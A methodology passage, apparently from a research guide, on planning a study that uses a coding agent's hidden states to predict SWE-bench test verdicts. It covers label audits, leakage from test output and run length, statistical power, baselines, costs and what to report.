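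*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) applied a tool of this kind, PatchDiff, to 877 accepted patches from three systems. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 incorrect patches. PatchDiff flagged 260 patches that differed from the reference, and 215 of these had passed all of the developers' tests. Such a difference is not always an error. People inspected 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

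The study's estimate from these counts is that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, assuming none of the undecided patches were errors. If all of them were errors, the estimate would be about 31%. PatchDiff's verdicts are therefore not a better ground truth than the tests, but they do identify attempts whose labels are in doubt.

The team reports the probe's AUROC on all attempts and on those where the verifiers agree. It also examines the disagreements, most of which will be patches that PatchDiff flagged even though they passed the tests. The reviewers first need to check a sample of these patches, since many of the differences PatchDiff found may be harmless. If the probe scores the flagged patches as highly as unflagged passes at the same task, it may be tracking what the tests accept. If it scores them as low as rejected patches, it may be detecting faults that the tests miss.

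Keeping only the attempts on which the verifiers agree would give cleaner labels but change the sample. This would remove 30% of the 877 accepted patches, probably including many for tasks with vague requirements. The remaining attempts may be easier to classify, so the AUROC could rise without the probe being any better. Some tasks might also lose their only passing attempt and be excluded from the within-task comparison. The team therefore reports the number of attempts and the base rate for each version of the sample.

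### Keeping the outcome out of the hidden states

Like Silva et al. and Esfandyaridoulabi et al., the team puts all ten attempts at a task in either the training data or the test data. An earlier paper by Kirin reported inflated results partly because it built several examples from each source item and then split them at random. Also splitting by software project would test more strictly whether the probe works on unfamiliar code.

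The benchmark runs its tests after the agent has finished, so its verdict never enters the model's context, but agents often run their own tests. Once the model has read "12 passed", its hidden states can encode that message, and a probe that detects it will predict the verdict well. Silva and colleagues read states throughout runs in which the agents could run tests, so part of their signal may come from test results the model had already read. The team uses only states from before the first test result, judge's comment or other feedback on the patch. If it also studies later states, it must give its baselines the same feedback.

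The point at which the team stops reading must not depend on the label either. In an early GSM8K test, Kirin cut each solution at the final-answer marker or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so the cutoff depended partly on whether the solution was right. A different problem arose in a logic test, where 56% of the 1,557 readable answers stated the correct conclusion before the cut.

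Kirin's later method avoids both problems. It uses the longest opening passage for which at least 75% of training responses have not yet stated an answer, and leaves out the responses that have. Kirin read 20 of these passages and found no stated answers, but the filter turned out to have missed one answer format, which affected 15 held-out responses. For coding runs, the team can choose the latest turn at which at least 75% of training runs have not yet received test output.

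A study that predicts verdicts from partial runs should count turns from the start, not as a fraction of the finished run. A quarter of the way through, a 40-turn run has reached turn 10 and a 120-turn run has reached turn 30, so the number of turns seen reveals how long the run will last, which no monitor could know while the agent was still working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect when they rebuilt Automata, a published predictor that represents each run as a path through a set of states.

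| What the predictor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First 25% of the run | 0.630 |
| A fixed number of turns, similar on average | 0.566 |
| A fixed number of tokens | 0.571 |
| Final length of the run, and nothing else | 0.614 |

Most of the advantage of the fractional checkpoint seems to come from leaked information about length.

The choice of turns also affects what a null result means. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), annotators reviewed 1,184 failed coding runs and marked where the decisive error began, which was at step 7 in the median run. So more than half of similar failed runs would not yet have gone wrong at turn 5, and a within-task AUROC near 0.5 would be unsurprising there. The team could read states at turns 5 and 10, and make turn 10 the main test if the 75% rule allows it. It should compare the two turns only on runs that reach turn 10, because otherwise the sample would differ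 between them.

It also reads the state at the end of the prompt. That state is the same for all attempts at a task, so its within-task AUROC must be 0.5, and any other value indicates a bug.

Finally, the team chooses the layer and token position on separate validation tasks, since picking the best layer on the test tasks would inflate the result. It also can't safely copy the choice from an earlier paper. Ribeiro and colleagues found that averaging over the program tended to work better on BigCodeBench, and using the last token on HumanEval.

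### Planning for a weak signal

A within-task AUROC depends on tasks with mixed outcomes, so the team needs to estimate how many such tasks it will have. If a task has a true success rate of $q$, the chance that $r$ attempts include both outcomes is $1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$, and the average number of success-failure pairs is $r(r-1)q(1-q)$.

| True success rate | Chance of both outcomes, 4 attempts | Average pairs | Chance of both outcomes, 10 attempts | Average pairs |
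|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.2 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 34% | 1.1 | 65% | 8.1 |
| 50% | 88% | 3.0 | 99.8% | 22.5 |

Ten attempts per task give 7.5 times as many pairs as four attempts. In the Laguna collection, 203 of the 500 tasks had mixed outcomes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could use only 142 of them because memory constraints led them to exclude runs longer than 16,000 tokens. They excluded these runs entirely rather than truncating them, because truncation would have tied the amount of text to the length of the run.

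With 142 mixed tasks, the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. To have an 80% chance of detecting a signal with a two-sided test at the 5% level, its distance from 0.5 must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The smallest detectable AUROC is therefore

$$0.5 + 2.80 \times 0.0193 \approx 0.554$$

Detecting a true value of 0.53 would take about 3.2 times as many mixed tasks, or roughly 460. If 142 of every 500 tasks are again mixed, the team would need about 1,600 tasks and 16,000 runs.

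It could instead make more attempts at the same tasks. For a predictor with no within-task signal, the standard error is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_u S_u F_u (S_u + F_u + 1)/12}}{\sum_u S_u F_u}$$

where $S_u$ and $F_u$ are the successes and failures at task $u$. If half of the attempts at each task succeed, going from ten attempts to twenty cuts $\sigma^2$ by 52%, slightly more than doubling the number of tasks would. But the formula ignores differences between tasks in how predictable failures are. Bulut found most of the early signal in three problems out of 22. If that is typical, adding tasks is safer.

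The team fixes the main test, the primary checkpoint and the random seeds before opening the test data. Even small details left open can affect the result. Kirin planned one analysis in advance but did not specify how to break ties when dividing questions into groups for cross-validation. Across 31 random tie-breaks, the gain from hidden states ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and its interval excluded zero in 16. The team should also state in advance how small a signal it would treat as negligible. Otherwise, a nonsignificant result shows only that the team did not detect a signal.

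### Comparisons that test other explanations

When the team reports pooled AUROC, it also reports how much the hidden states improve on a task-only baseline, which predicts the outcome from the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same task. In the LiveClawBench runs, this baseline alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.894 for predicting failure. Adding features of the complete run raised the AUROC to 0.923 but hardly changed the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

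A predictor that combines hidden states with simple baseline features has to actually use those features. Kirin first compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few simple features, which left the simple features with almost no weight. The combined probe then scored about the same as the probe that used only hidden states. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the simple features afterwards fixed this.

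The team fits a length baseline that predicts the verdict from only the number of tokens and turns used by the checkpoint. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reports that harder SWE-bench Verified tasks have longer runs and more failures, so length can act as a proxy for difficulty when a score pools tasks. Comparing the probe with this baseline within a task tests whether the probe detects more than a slow or wordy attempt.

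A *text reader* is a language model, fine-tuned on the same training tasks, that reads the task and the run up to the checkpoint and predicts the verdict. One reader may not be enough. On Kirin's first set of logic questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. A reader based on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.552, a simple word-based classifier 0.641, and DeBERTa-v3-large 0.770. With only the Qwen reader for comparison, the hidden states would have seemed to contain a lot of information missing from the text. DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 after a change in the labelling rule, so a reader can fail because its training is unreliable as well as because the text lacks the information.

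To measure the model's stated confidence, the team asks it how likely its patch is to work. They ask in a copy of the run so that the question cannot affect what the agent does next. They then calibrate the replies on the same labels used to train the probe.

Shuffling verdicts among attempts at the same task keeps each task's success rate but breaks any link between a verdict and its attempt. Repeating this many times on the held-out scores gives the spread of within-task AUROCs to expect by chance. Retraining the probe on shuffled verdicts checks the whole procedure. Kirin did this for a probe that ranked finished answers and found accuracies of 0.33 to 0.42, where chance was 0.28. The cause of this excess is unknown, so Kirin compared each probe with its own shuffled version as well as with chance.

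A study that reports a null result also needs to show that its procedure can find a signal when one is present. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues inserted a feature that encoded the outcome, and their probe found it with an AUROC of 1.000. An artificial signal about as weak as the smallest one the study hopes to detect would be a harder test.

### What the study costs

The median run in the collection released by Silva and colleagues has 36,000 tokens. If the average is close to that, 5,000 runs contain about 180 million tokens. A team that reuses public runs doesn't have to generate them, but it still has to pass the stored tokens through the model to recover the hidden states.

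Storage depends on how many states the team keeps. Silva and colleagues sampled every fifth generated token, which gave 7.5 million positions for Laguna on this benchmark. At two bytes per number, saving 2,048 numbers from each of five layers at each of those positions would take about 150 GB. Saving the same layers only at the end of the prompt and at two later checkpoints would take about 0.3 GB.

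Human review is probably the largest expense. At an assumed half an hour per patch, reviewing 400 patches takes 200 hours, and a second review of 100 of them adds 50. Repairing tests can be much cheaper. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated loop that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. They also report that, in a study of basic Python problems, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. The team must repair the tests before assigning final labels, and must check that the reference patch still passes.

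### If the aim is only to route tasks

A team that only wants to send hard tasks to a stronger model can run a simpler study. It needs to estimate task difficulty, so it can read the state at the end of the prompt and skip the within-task test, the later checkpoints and the comparisons with the text and length of the run. It can also make fewer attempts per task and cover a wider range of tasks instead.

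A study that uses verdicts to train a router still needs to split its data by task and audit the labels. Label errors shared by every attempt at a task are especially harmful here, because a broken test makes an easy task look impossible, and the router would send that task to the strongest model unnecessarily. Calibration also matters more, because the router compares a probability of success against a price.

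The hidden states should also predict verdicts better than information that is easier to obtain. Ge and colleagues, as cited by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, predicted success on new SWE-bench Verified tasks before the run started, with an AUROC of 0.841, or 0.786 from the problem statement alone. Another model's results on the same tasks may also be enough. Across the 500 tasks, the success rates of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B correlated at 0.86. However, other models' results can mislead. On SWE-rebench, a policy that started from them solved 46.1 tasks on average, compared with 52.5 for one that started with no information.

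### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train models on verdicts, and much of it applies here. They ask for the verifier's version and settings, its error rates with an interval, the share of invalid responses, and the release of verdicts and code. They also ask that error rates be measured on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. A probing study usually leaves its model unchanged, so measuring the error rates once is enough unless the study compares several models.

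Their protocol uses false positive and false negative rates, but the audit above gives $a$ and $b$. A study should report both pairs, and can convert one pair into the other. If the tests accept half of all attempts, an $a$ of 2% and a $b$ of 10% correspond to a false positive rate of 1/46, or 2.2%, and a false negative rate of 5/54, or 9.3%.

The table compares their protocol with what a probing study needs, which depends on whether the probe is claimed to detect something about the individual attempt or only to route tasks.

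| Item to report | Claim about the attempt | Routing | In the training protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier version, settings and missing verdicts | yes | yes | yes |
| Definition of success and timeout rules | yes | yes | partly |
| Audited error rates with intervals | yes | yes | yes |
| Whether verifier errors follow the probe's score | yes | yes | no |
| Results with a second verifier | yes | useful | partly |
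| Split by task, and how the team chose the layer | yes | yes | no |
| Checkpoint rule and number of runs excluded | yes | no | no |
| Mixed tasks, pairs and smallest detectable AUROC | yes | no | no |
| Pooled AUROC and gain over a task-only baseline | yes | yes | no |
| Within-task AUROC | yes | no | no |
| Length, text reader and stated confidence | yes | no | no |
| Shuffled labels | yes | yes | no |
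| Calibration | useful | yes | no |
| Released verdicts and code | yes | yes | yes |

Unlike the worked study, the protocol also includes testing more than one family of models and using benchmarks newer than the models' training data, with a check for contamination. A model trained on a project's fix may produce a working patch by recalling it, and a probe could then predict success by detecting that the code is familiar. Repeated attempts do not fully solve this, because the model may recall the fix on only some of them.
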